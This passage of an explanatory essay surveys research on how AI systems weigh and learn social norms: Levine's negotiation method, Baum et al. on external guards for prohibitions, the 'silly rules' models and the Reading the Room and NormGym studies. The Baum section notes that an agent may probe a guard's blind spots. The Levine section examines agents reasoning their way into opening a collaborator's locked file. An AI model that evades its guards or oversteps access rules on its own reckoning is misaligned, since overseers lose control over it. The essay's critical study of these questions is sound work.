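where C is the cost of using the method. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile if it is likely to improve the outcome by more than it costs.

But the subtraction makes the result depend on the choice of units. If a programmer measures one person's gains in units half as large, the product doubles while the amount subtracted stays the same, so the machine may deliberate more only because the units changed. The units don't matter when the product is used only to rank arrangements, because every score changes by the same factor. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible formalisation. Designers could fix the problem by agreeing on a common scale.

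They tested the idea on four language models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) with 240 cases in which an AI agent might break a rule. In one case, an agent needs a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator it can't reach. In the 120 easy cases, following the rule and simulating a negotiation lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule does a little harm and benefits everybody. One prompt told the models to apply rules, another to simulate a negotiation, and a third to choose between the two according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. A fourth prompt just asked for a yes or no.

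All four prompts worked almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard ones, models that applied rules wrote little but were often wrong, while models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models that chose their own method fell in between on both accuracy and length. Having the choice seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

These results show that models can carry out the method and can often tell when it is worth the effort, but not that the method gives the right moral answers. The researchers marked answers by the same standard of mutual benefit that the negotiation prompt told the models to use. In every hard case, the correct answer was to break the rule, so the test set couldn't measure how often a model would wrongly justify a violation that seemed to benefit everyone. The collaborator may have locked the file for a reason the agent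 doesn't know, and a simulated collaborator can't raise that reason as an objection.

### Prohibitions that leave no choice

If a machine may reopen any rule, its firmest prohibitions are only as reliable as its latest calculation. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that some prohibitions need a different implementation from other norms. Their argument has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning shapes a model only by scoring its behaviour. The model therefore learns a prohibition as a price on certain actions, which it can weigh against their benefits.
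2. Two models that behave identically whenever they are scored will get identical scores, even if they would behave differently at other times. So training can't establish that a model will always respect a prohibition.
3. Where a prohibition has to hold without fail, the forbidden action should be unavailable, not just unattractive. A guard outside the trained model, with fixed rules that people can verify, should remove the option.
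4. Other norms are "open-textured", which means that somebody has to interpret them case by case. Nobody can list every form of manipulation or misleading framing in advance, so these norms still depend on trained dispositions and human oversight.

One objection is that developers now give models written rules to consult as they work, some of which set fixed limits. Baum and colleagues answer that training also determines how a model responds to those rules, so the second step applies to them too. The answer is sound, but it shows only that scored behaviour can't prove unconditional compliance. Training may still produce such compliance, and Baum and colleagues take no position on how often it does.

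A better reply is to question the division between firm and open-textured norms. "Never serve a guest food that will harm them" seems to be a firm norm, but a guard can block only the violations it recognises. It would have to identify who is allergic and what is in the sauce, probably through learned perception. Applying a firm norm therefore takes much of the interpretation that the fourth step assigns to open-textured ones. Baum and colleagues accept that a guard needs learned components to interpret the world. They argue that these are safer than the agent because they have no task of their own, so their mistakes won't systematically favour the agent's goals. But they also accept that the agent may search for the guard's blind spots. This means a guard can make a violation much less likely, but not impossible.

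Removing options also works better for prohibitions than for duties. A lock can stop the waiter's arm from putting the peanut dish in front of an allergic guest, but it can't make the waiter speak up when the guest reaches for a neighbour's plate. To force a warning, the lock would have to block every other action at the right moment, and recognising that moment takes the kind of judgement the lock was supposed to make unnecessary. A lock also rules out justified exceptions. Most participants in the mural case would let the father paint over the mural to save his son, so they would presumably want a machine in his place to be able to do the same.

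A lock therefore makes sense where a violation would be serious and easy to specify, and where an acceptable exception is less likely than an error of judgement. These conditions don't separate moral rules from other norms. The norm against manipulation is moral, but nobody can specify it fully. The side from which the waiter serves is only a convention, and a programmer could easily lock it, though there would be little point. A lock could stop the waiter from serving peanuts to anyone whose allergy card lists them, but the waiter would still need ranked reasons and some judgement about the risk to decide when to interrupt a toast.

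## What do rules with no direct benefit do for a community, and should a machine follow them?

The robot waiter's rules about plates, toasts and allergies each help somebody at the table. Communities also enforce many rules that don't seem to help anyone, and a machine that learns by inferring people's goals may leave these out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with the Awá, a small hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, using an ethnography by Hernando, Politis and González Ruibal, *Ontology of the self and material culture* (2010).

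Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They make each arrow 1.4 to 1.7 metres long, to suit its owner's height, and use only dark feathers. They smoke the shaft, point and feathers over a grill, then keep the arrows warm in smoke unless they bundle them for storage. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

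Suppose an AI system had to learn arrow-making by watching the Awá. If it used inverse reinforcement learning, it might conclude that the goal was an arrow that flies straight. It would keep smoking the shaft, which may harden and straighten the wood, but it would stop smoking the feathers, let the arrows go cold and use feathers of any colour. The arrows would work but break the group's rules. One Awá man makes his arrows differently, 2.3 metres long and with bright feathers. Among the Awá, bright feathers belong on the headbands and bracelets that women make for men's religious rituals. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

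The mockery is good evidence of rules about length and colour, but it doesn't show that anyone would object to a cold arrow. An AI that copied every step would avoid giving offence, but it might over-imitate, which means copying behaviours that neither the task nor any enforced norm requires. The ethnographers also call the strange arrows "another sign" of the man's estrangement, so the villagers may mock the arrows because he is already an outsider.

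Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if one person following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, and "important" if it does. A speed limit is important because drivers who obey it make other people safer. A dress code that requires head coverings is silly because a bare head doesn't materially harm anyone, even if it offends everyone who sees it. The label is deliberately provocative, and people who follow such rules often care deeply about them. The question is why a group would put so much effort into enforcing them.

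### A model of who will step in

Their explanation concerns third-party punishment, which is sanctioning by someone whom the violation didn't harm. A person who is robbed depends on bystanders to step in, but can't know beforehand how many of them would. Silly rules give people more chances to find out. The model repeats the following steps:

1. Each member of the group decides whether to stay or leave. Leaving pays 0, and nobody who leaves comes back, because they learn nothing afterwards that could change their mind.
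2. Those who stay meet in random pairs. Chance selects a rule for each meeting, and *d*, the density of silly rules, is the probability that the rule is silly.
3. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations. They pay a small cost *c* at each meeting to signal this, and everyone present sees the signal.
4. Chance makes one member of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander.
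5. An outsider, the "scofflaw", obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
6. If the rule is important, the victim gains *R* when the scofflaw obeys and loses *R* when the scofflaw doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

The paper's payoff formulas contradict this description (one adds *c* to a punishing bystander's payoff instead of subtracting it), but only the description fits the rest of the argument.

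Members know the rules and the payoffs, but not what share of the group are punishers. If *R* is 1 and that share is *θ*, the victim of an attempted violation can expect a payoff of *θ* − (1 − *θ*), or 2*θ* − 1. Ignoring the cost of signalling, staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

Silly rules don't displace important ones in this model. They add extra meetings in between, so at a density of 0.9 there are ten meetings for every important one. To keep the important meetings equally valuable overall, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adjust the discount factor *γ*:

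γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ)

If *γ* is 0.9 without silly rules, it becomes 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 at a density of 0.9. The discounted number of meetings rises from 10 to 100, but only a tenth of them are important, so the discounted number of important meetings stays at 10.

### Cheap evidence

Each member's belief about the share of punishers consists of two numbers, *α* for punishers and *β* for non-punishers. The estimated share is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and each meeting adds 1 to the matching number. Someone with long experience of a stable group might start with 30 and 20, which gives an estimate of 0.6. Meeting one non-punisher lowers it only to 30/51, or about 0.59. After an upheaval, a member might have the same estimate but far less confidence, with starting numbers of 1.2 and 0.8. Meeting one non-punisher then lowers the estimate to 1.2/3, or 0.4, and the group no longer looks worth staying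 in.

The member could stay a little longer to observe more partners, but in a group with only important rules, every observation carries a risk of harm. At an estimate of 0.4, a victim expects to lose 0.2. Each member is the victim half the time, so the expected loss per observation averages 0.1. At a density of 0.9, the member can make ten observations for the same expected loss, because nobody can get hurt in nine of the ten meetings. If six of those ten partners are punishers, the estimate rises to 7.2/13, or about 0.55, and the member stays.

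Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, the value of perfect information falls to zero as the density *d* approaches 1, which means members would gain almost nothing by knowing the true share of punishers from the start. In the proof, a member stays for 1/√(1 − *d*) meetings and then decides. At a density of 0.99, the member stays for 10 meetings, of which 0.1 on average are important, and at 0.9999 for 100 meetings, of which 0.01 on average are important. The member can therefore collect as much evidence as necessary at almost no risk.

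### False alarms and real decline

Signalling usually takes some effort or resources, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 100 agents for each combination of settings. Each time step contained an average of one important meeting per agent.

| Scenario | True share of punishers | Starting numbers | Effect of a high density of silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 0.6 | 30 and 20 | More members leave and more groups collapse, unless signalling is very cheap |
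| False alarm | 0.6 | 1.2 and 0.8 | If signalling is cheap, more groups survive |
| Real decline | 0.4 | 1.2 and 0.8 | If signalling is cheap, groups collapse sooner |

After a false alarm that punishers had become too rare, about 75% of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed 250 time steps later, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members. When punishers really had become too rare, most high-density groups collapsed within a few time steps, while low-density groups took much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this faster collapse as an advantage because members of such a group do better by leaving, but it is an advantage only if they have somewhere else to go and can't repair their group.

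In the settled group, members learn little from silly rules, and punishers lose something each time they signal. With 60% punishers, a member gains 0.1 on average from each important meeting. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, a punisher who loses 0.02 per signal loses 0.2 over the same period, while one who loses 0.0005 per signal loses only 0.005. Because only punishers bear this loss, they have the most reason to leave, and their departure makes the group worse for everyone else.

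The model probably understates the burden of real silly rules. Only outsiders comply with the rules in it, so it leaves out the effort members make, such as spending four hours a day on arrows. The benefit also depends on the model's assumption that anyone who punishes one kind of violation punishes every kind. If the villagers who mock bright feathers are not the ones who would stop a thief, neighbours who watch them react to feathers will be misled about who would punish theft.

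### Learning to punish

Agents in that model know how to punish from the start. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that have to learn how to punish. The published version is *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

Each population had 12 agents, and eight at a time foraged in a small two-dimensional world. Berries were plentiful, came in 24 colours and were worth four points each. Pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 time steps, when it reduced the value of every later berry to one point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to tell which one had poisoned it. Machine-learning researchers call this a credit assignment problem.

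Agents could also zap each other with a beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In some populations, pink berries were taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour to the others but not to itself. Anyone who zapped a marked agent gained a net 15 points, and the zap removed the mark. In other populations, the taboo also covered one harmless berry. A third set had no taboos. Each agent was a separate neural network that received only pixels as input and learned from its own rewards, with no concept of a norm or a punishment.

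In experiments by Köster and colleagues, agents without taboos never learned to avoid poisonous berries. Agents with a taboo on the poisonous pink berries did, and they got more total reward even after subtracting the losses from zapping each other as punishment. Other populations had an additional "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry. They punished more at first but later ate fewer forbidden berries altogether, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. The researchers trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of rules and divided training into ten periods. Total reward was higher with the silly rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, although the difference in the sixth is not statistically significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

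Köster and colleagues attribute the result to enforcement being a more general skill than compliance. Zapping a marked agent takes the same skills whatever the agent ate, but avoiding a forbidden berry requires learning to recognise that particular berry. Banning the harmless berry therefore gave agents extra practice at punishing. Once punishment was quick and reliable, agents learned from it to leave the pink berries alone.

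To check this, the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with the silly rule zapped a marked agent sooner and were slower to approach a pink berry. Populations that punished more in early training also tended to spend less time poisoned later. This correlation was strong among populations with one taboo (−0.79) but weaker and statistically uncertain among those with two (−0.39), perhaps because nearly all the two-taboo populations punished a lot.

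The 2020 version reports another benefit of the silly rule. Some populations with only the important rule relapsed into zapping innocent agents, but populations that also had the silly rule didn't. Each zap of an innocent agent loses the group 55 points, compared with 20 for zapping a marked one. The silly rule's advantage also tended to be larger when learning was harder, with more kinds of berry or a slower poison, though the trend was uneven.

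These experiments show that a rule with no direct benefit can raise a group's total reward, but not that it works better than a useful rule would. A taboo on a second poisonous berry might have given the agents just as much practice and also prevented some poisoning. One advantage of silly rules is that learners can practise on violations that haven't hurt anyone. The gain in total reward appeared only in the middle of training, but every agent in the experiment started at the same time, whereas a real community always has children and newcomers who still have to learn.

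Köster and colleagues also changed the meaning of "important" to cover any rule that directly affects somebody's welfare, including that of the person who follows it. By the 2018 definition, the taboo on pink berries would itself be silly, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. Similarly, a seat belt rule would be mainly silly by the older definition but important by the newer one. The newer definition seems more useful for a machine that cares about the people it serves.

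### Do small rules predict large ones?

In both simulations, the researchers built in the link between enforcing silly rules and enforcing important ones. Whether that link exists among people is an empirical question. The best evidence that people take silly rules seriously comes from *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), a series of online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic task, a participant moves a circle across a screen, past a traffic light that starts out red. They start with 20 units of money and lose one every second. The stated rule is to wait for green, but nobody enforces it, and breaking it affects no one else.

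Waiting cost participants about half the money, yet 70% waited. Among those who first had to answer questions about how the payments worked, 58% did. The participants who waited were also more likely to be conditional cooperators, people who contribute to a joint project if others do. So how a person treats a silly rule is some evidence of how they will treat an important one. But the experiments measured whether people obey rules, while both simulations depend on people punishing those who break them, and someone who obeys a pointless rule might still not act when others break an important one.

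*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* comes closer to the mechanism Köster and colleagues propose. It examines whether people who watch others punish certain violations apply what they learned to violations they haven't seen before.

### Silly is not the same as conventional

It is tempting to treat "silly" as another word for "conventional" and "important" as another word for "moral". The two distinctions answer different questions. Whether a rule is silly depends on what happens when someone breaks it. Whether it is a convention, a social norm or a moral rule depends on why people follow it and what they think would release them from it. All six combinations are possible:

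| | Important | Silly |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Drive on the right | Wear a buttonhole flower on the left |
| Social norm | Wait your turn in a queue | Wear dark clothes to a funeral |
| Moral rule | Don't serve a guest harmful food | Cover your head in public, for people who think this binding everywhere |

Driving on the right is a clear example of an important convention. Driving on the left would work just as well, but once everyone has settled on the right, a driver who ignores the rule may kill someone. People also punish drivers who break it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) classes driving on the correct side as both conventional and normative, where "normative" means that a community's usual pattern of sanctions encourages it.

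Silly conventions are harder to find because, on Lewis's strict definition, everyone prefers that everyone else conform, so each person who conforms gives the others something they want. The buttonhole flower counts as a silly convention only because satisfying a preference for matching flowers isn't a material benefit. Most of the rules that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call silly are better described as social norms.

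The head covering shows that a machine can't tell whether an authority may suspend a rule from whether the rule is silly. A believer may say that going bareheaded would be wrong even if the government allowed it and everyone else did it. By Turiel's criteria that is a moral judgement, although the act has no victim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the Awá's arrow rules as moral principles too. The mockery isn't enough to establish whether they are, because it doesn't show whether the Awá would think it wrong for another people to use bright feathers on arrows.

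### Two mistakes about rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict two errors by an AI system that doesn't distinguish silly rules from important ones. One is to expect all rules to vary equally from place to place, even though important rules tend to change only for a reason and silly rules can change without one. If such a system learned in one country that people cover their heads and obey speed limits, and then moved to another, it would be too confident that people there cover their heads and not confident enough that they obey speed limits.

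The prediction needs a correction for conventions. The rule about which side to drive on is important, yet it differs between Britain and France, and neither side is safer. Still, every country with traffic needs *some* rule about sides. A machine should therefore estimate separately whether a rule exists and what it requires. Knowing that the matter is important helps with the first estimate. For the second, the machine needs to know whether other rules would have worked equally well, and if so, it has to learn the rule locally.

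The other error is to treat every enforced rule as equally valuable. This does no harm as long as the machine can obey them all. When it can't, it will cut back on all of them equally, though it should give up silly rules first. For example, a robot clearing a burning restaurant shouldn't hold people back at the door because the dress code requires jackets.

A robot that measures only normative demand is prone to this mistake, because the Awá mock a man for his feathers while many drivers forgive speeding. The robot also needs information about who would be worse off if someone broke the rule and nobody noticed.

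Ignoring a silly rule can still do harm, which the definition leaves out because it isn't a direct result of the act. If an AI makes bright-feathered arrows for an Awá hunter, his neighbours will laugh at him. A machine that saves time by skipping silly rules may expose its user to this kind of harm, so the user should have a say in whether the time saved is worth it.

### Rules that only look useless

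All this assumes that someone can tell which rules are silly. Köster and colleagues mention Latin American groups that add a handful of ash when they cook maize. Most can explain it only as tradition. The ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a disease that causes diarrhoea, dermatitis and dementia and can be fatal. If a kitchen robot left out the ash, the meal would taste fine and people would fall ill much later, the same delayed harm as with the pink berry. The Awá's smoke might also have a hidden use, such as protecting feathers from insects.

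A rule with a hidden benefit isn't silly. A machine that can't see the benefit can't be sure of that, but it can estimate how likely the rule is to be silly. Adding ash is little trouble and might prevent serious harm, so the robot should keep doing it even if it thinks a benefit unlikely. The case for keeping a rule that looks useless weakens as the rule becomes more burdensome, or as people investigate it and find no benefit. Chemists have explained what the ash does, and an AI system that knows the explanation can also recognise when another ingredient would work.

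It can also be a mistake to assume that a rule is effective because its purpose is obvious. In the simulated orchards of *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), norms about managing resources kept the apple fields from drying out and raised the agents' total reward. But some of the norms had much weaker effects, possibly because the apples agents gave up now offset those saved for later.

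### Silly rules that oppress

Some silly rules harm the people who have to follow them. A compulsory head covering, for example, usually burdens only women. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) gives norms about gender roles as an example of norms that don't always benefit society. The 2018 model can't represent this kind of harm, because the only loss its members incur is from signaling.

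In the Hear This Idea interview *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, Hadfield focuses on the practice of enforcing norms rather than on particular norms. She points out that once agents have learned to enforce a taboo, they can use the same skill to enforce one on another berry that turns out to be harmful or scarce. But the skill works equally well for bad rules. Köster's agents earned the same reward for zapping those who had eaten the harmless berry as for zapping those who had eaten the poisonous one.

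A more convincing answer comes from the model itself, in which the group benefits from having many silly rules that demand little of its members, whatever the rules are about. A community that stopped policing women's hair could learn just as much about its members from rules about funerals or table manners. So the general usefulness of silly rules is never a good argument for one that hurts somebody, and a machine shouldn't accept it as one.

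A machine may inadvertently help a bad rule persist. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that designers may train robots on texts such as old children's stories, whose norms people have abandoned or soon will. Hadfield argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that AI systems should adapt as a community's norms change, but robots can also slow that change. *If others abide by the rule, I follow suit* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, reports that people break even arbitrary rules more readily when more of their peers do, so robots that never break a rule may help to preserve it.

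### Robots that let silly violations pass

A machine has some reason to follow harmless silly rules, since people may copy a robot that openly ignores them. But the 2018 model suggests that the robot's own obedience matters less than how it reacts when others disobey. Community members learn from bystanders' readiness to punish, so a robot that follows a dress code but never objects when others break it would still seem unwilling to punish.

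Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether adding many machines that ignore silly rules would have the same effect as having fewer silly rules, but leave the question open. The effect could be worse, because the machines could make people's evidence about the group misleading, while having fewer silly rules would only reduce that evidence. Suppose 25 robots join a group of 100 people, 60 of whom are punishers. The robots would step in to stop a robbery but ignore how people dress. For important rules, the share of punishers would rise to 85 out of 125, or 0.68. But anyone judging by reactions to dress would count 60 out of 125, or 0.48, and conclude that the group was no longer worth staying in.

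This happens only if people interpret a robot's indifference as they would a neighbour's. If they know that robots ignore dress on principle, they will disregard that indifference, and the effect is much like having fewer silly rules. A designer can solve most of the problem by making it widely known which violations a robot will act on. That seems better than having robots scold people about their clothes, because many people doubt that a robot has the standing to criticise them.

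Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wonder whether silly rules would become rigid and lose their value as signals if robots enforced every one of them. If a machine corrected every badly made arrow before any villager reacted, the Awá would no longer learn from the arrows which of their neighbours were willing to enforce a rule.

Silly rules are also useful for studying the normative competence of language models, as *Reading the Room* (2026) does, because a model can't infer such a rule just from what would hurt someone.

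## Can AI systems work out which local rules a group enforces?

In Gillian Hadfield's work, normative competence means detecting sanctions, attributing them to particular behaviours and adjusting to them. Attribution is usually the hard part. If guests fall silent after a robot waiter brings the soup, the robot may have served from the wrong side or spoken during a toast, or the silence may have nothing to do with the robot.

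### A debate with a hidden entry rule

In *Reading the Room*, Andrea Wynn and colleagues turned this problem into a debate among three language models about hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test set. Two of the models, both GPT-5 Nano, know the group's rule and always follow it. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model that answers better after reading the others' reasoning. Each model gives a first answer, then revises it over three rounds. If the newcomer's latest message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning; otherwise, they reply "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part more and more.

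Wynn and colleagues used 48 arbitrary norms so that a model couldn't succeed by recalling familiar ones from its training. Thirty-eight concern wording or format, such as including a check mark or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten involve invented words, such as writing "drendal" instead of "and". Nobody tells the newcomer the rule, because that would turn the task into following instructions. The researchers argue that real sanctions often don't reveal the rule either, since people go quiet or keep away, and online communities often remove posts without explanation.

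A newcomer with only a memory of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 0.3. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, for this baseline didn't solve the problem. However, the newcomer's instructions never mentioned that the group might have a rule. It was told to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if the others wouldn't engage, so a newcomer that answered a refusal with friendlier or fuller arguments was roughly following its instructions. The result is better evidence that models don't suspect a hidden rule than that they can't find one. Failing to suspect a rule is still a practical weakness, because newcomers to real groups often get no warning either.

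### Four ways to find the rule

The researchers then added a "normative module", a component that edits the newcomer's messages to fit the group's norm. They compared four designs, running them on GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B:

- **Direct edit** shows a model transcripts of the group's debates and asks it to make the newcomer's message consistent with the patterns in them. It never states a rule.
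- **Infer and edit** asks for a summary of the rule in one or two sentences, then edits the message to fit the summary.
- **Theory of mind** records the newcomer's own guess and what each of the other agents seems to believe about the norm, then combines these into a revised guess.
- **Contrastive** compares the group's own messages with newcomer messages that met with refusals, and looks for the simplest rule that separates them.

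The direct edit module was the most reliable, with an average compliance rate of 61%. The infer and edit module reached 63% with Gemma but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen, probably because a wrong summary spoils the edits that follow. The theory of mind module did especially well on symbols. The contrastive module learned some word substitutions and conversational rules extremely well but scored zero on many other norms. Compliance also varied by model, averaging 69% across the modules for Gemma, 36% for Qwen and 35% for GPT-5 Nano.

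The kind of norm made a large difference too. These are averages over modules and models, and some of the kinds overlap:

| What the norm requires | Example | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Insert an invented word, often in a set place | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Use something at least so many times | "Result" at least twice | 42% |
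| Control the message as a whole | Fewer than 30 words | 32% |
| Replace a word with an invented one | "Drendal" for "and" | 30% |
| Use something exactly so many times | "True" exactly twice | 17% |

A model can satisfy the easiest norms with a single insertion, but the hardest require attention to every sentence. Even Gemma managed only 28% on exact counts. In some of these failures, the model may have found the rule but failed to carry it out. The paper's figures for individual norms differ between its analysis and its full table. For example, the check mark norm is at 79% in the analysis and 55% in the table. The norm of using "true" exactly twice has low scores in both, at 6% and 5%.

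The scores depend on the particular norm and the module's design, so they don't measure a general skill at finding rules. With direct edit, Qwen began 62% of its messages with "gramblix" when that was the norm, but under 2% with "zorbax" when the norm required that word instead. The module designs also made some norms needlessly hard. The contrastive module's editing prompt requires plain text with "no special characters", which conflicts with about a third of the norms. The theory-of-mind prompts include an instruction to ignore differences in length, so the model has little chance of discovering a 30-word limit.

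On six norms, Qwen complied 20.0% of the time using the theory-of-mind module, compared with 2.1% using infer and edit. When the model also guessed what the others thought about the newcomer, compliance rose only to 21.1%, and each update took 40% more calls to the model.

### Copying quirks along with the rule

In the next experiment, individual members of the group had quirks that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one member writes everything in lower case and another puts exclamation marks everywhere. A newcomer with normative competence would learn to add the smiley face and ignore the quirks.

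Models that followed the norm better also copied more quirks, and many models copied the quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the quirks were a star and the words "side" and "velmish". The theory-of-mind module produced a rule that every message needed all four, and gave them made-up functions, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points. In another debate, the norm was to include a star, but the contrastive module identified "velmish" as the norm.

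Copying everything is a sensible strategy when it has no penalty, because it ensures that the newcomer includes whatever the group requires. Direct edit's prompt also encourages this by instructing the model to match the patterns in the transcripts, and infer and edit receives only examples of members following the norm. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules give a fairer test because they also consider the newcomer's failures. They copied somewhat less, but they still copied, even though they could have detected that a member without a given quirk still took part in the debate. The theory-of-mind module had no speaker labels, which made it harder to tell that a habit belonged to one member.

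Wynn and colleagues then made copying harder by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a 14-line sonnet or laying out at least twelve numbered steps. The newcomer and its module were told about the limit, so a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. But accuracy and compliance fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the module models, both fell by more than half.

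The researchers infer from the falling scores that the models went on copying, because scores fell most for the models that had copied most before. This is plausible, but the sonnets may also have made a small norm, such as a single symbol, harder to spot in the transcripts.

Children also over-imitate, often because they take the unnecessary steps in an adult's demonstration to be norms, but they do so selectively. *Reading the Room* cites a study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues in which preschoolers copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a material cost. The comparison with models is only suggestive, because the children and the models did different tasks. A child watching an adult may get hints from the adult's face and voice about which steps matter, while the models had only transcripts.

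### Learning from restraint and from punishment

Language models have to attribute sanctions by whatever reasoning a prompt brings out. Other programs have the attribution step built in. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan had a learner watch three experienced agents in a simulated orchard for 300 time steps. It began with a list of 68 possible norms and a low belief in each. It assumed that the others shared a set of norms and otherwise pursued their own interests, so an agent that passed up a benefit gave it evidence of a norm. After each action, it updated its belief in every norm *ν* by Bayes' rule:

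P(*ν* | action) ∝ P(action | *ν*) × P(*ν*)

Suppose the learner gives a 5% chance to a norm against entering someone else's territory to take apples. As an illustration, suppose also that an agent would walk past such apples 80% of the time if the norm exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Each time the learner sees this happen, the odds that the norm exists are multiplied by four, so five sightings raise them from 1:19 to 1,024:19, a probability of about 98%. Nobody has to break the norm or punish anyone, so the method can learn prohibitions that everyone obeys. But the learner must know what the agents want, and here the designers supplied that knowledge.

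With five norms in force, the learner acquired 83% of them, where a norm counts as acquired once its probability reaches 95%. However, only 32% of the norms it acquired were real, or about four out of roughly 13. Some of the extra norms overlapped logically with others, and some came from coincidence. Because the agents regularly cleaned the river, the learner never observed anyone moving while the river was more than 55% dirty, and it inferred that moving then was forbidden. It also missed a real norm, the duty of farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them, so the learner rarely observed the duty being fulfilled and gave it a probability of only 0.4.

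This over-learning resembles that of the language models, even though the program does not imitate text. Part of the problem therefore lies in the evidence, because compliant behaviour fits many rules besides the real ones. A learner could rule out more of the false rules by noticing what people do without being punished.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn from punishment directly. The agents can zap one another, and each of them has access to a record of every zap and every occasion when an agent could have zapped another but didn't. From this record, each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability *p* that the group would punish what it is looking at. The agent then receives an extra reward or penalty for its own zapping:

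- +α if it zaps when *p* is at least 0.5
- −β if it zaps when *p* is below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't zap

Zaps hurt their targets, so agents also learn to avoid what the group punishes. In one game, berries grow faster when most of the bushes are the same colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Groups with classifiers came closer to growing a single colour and earned more on average. They didn't zap less than other groups, so the gain must have come from how they used their zaps.

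These groups amplified whatever pattern of punishment happened to appear early, and some settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. In a second game, agents that learned only from zaps they had witnessed did worse than those with the full record, but still better than agents without a classifier. The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after a while because the groups' early gains otherwise faded, possibly because a classifier forgets how to recognise a violation once agents stop committing it. It was also unusually easy to tell what an agent had done in these games, because its colour showed what it had last planted, or that it had been eating instead, a signal that dinner guests don't give.

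### Stronger models in an unfamiliar café

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on current language models. A model enters a simulated café as a newcomer among five to nine other agents, with a simple errand such as taking a seat and then leaving. One of 50 arbitrary norms is in force, and a red X appears for one time step on anyone who breaks it. The model is told to look for a norm and can revise its written guess after each of 200 steps. The researchers then freeze the guess and test the model in new episodes, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. The model succeeds only if it finishes its errand without breaking the norm.

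| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% |
| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | Each social group sits in its own area | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% |
| All | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% |

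Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 24.0% of the episodes, and none of the four small open models exceeded 3.3%. Size clearly helps, so a 4B newcomer alone is a poor guide to what AI can do. But even the best model failed almost half the time, on norms that had nothing to do with text format. The best human performance on each of 25 norms averaged 88%, so the tasks are solvable, though a typical person would presumably score lower. The models applied what they had learned fairly well in layouts they hadn't seen, where Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 51.3% of episodes.

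The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others break the norm, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol held the hypothesis that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another social group. It then saw 173 such moves go unpunished, but revised the hypothesis only after getting a red X itself. A Bayesian learner would have dropped it after a few of those moves. Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on that and on their own mistakes. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success on new norms from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

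The results on over-imitation are more encouraging. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant shared habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms. It did worse on the other two, both about forbidden doors, in one case because it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing. The test doesn't show how often a shared habit would mislead the model on harder norms.

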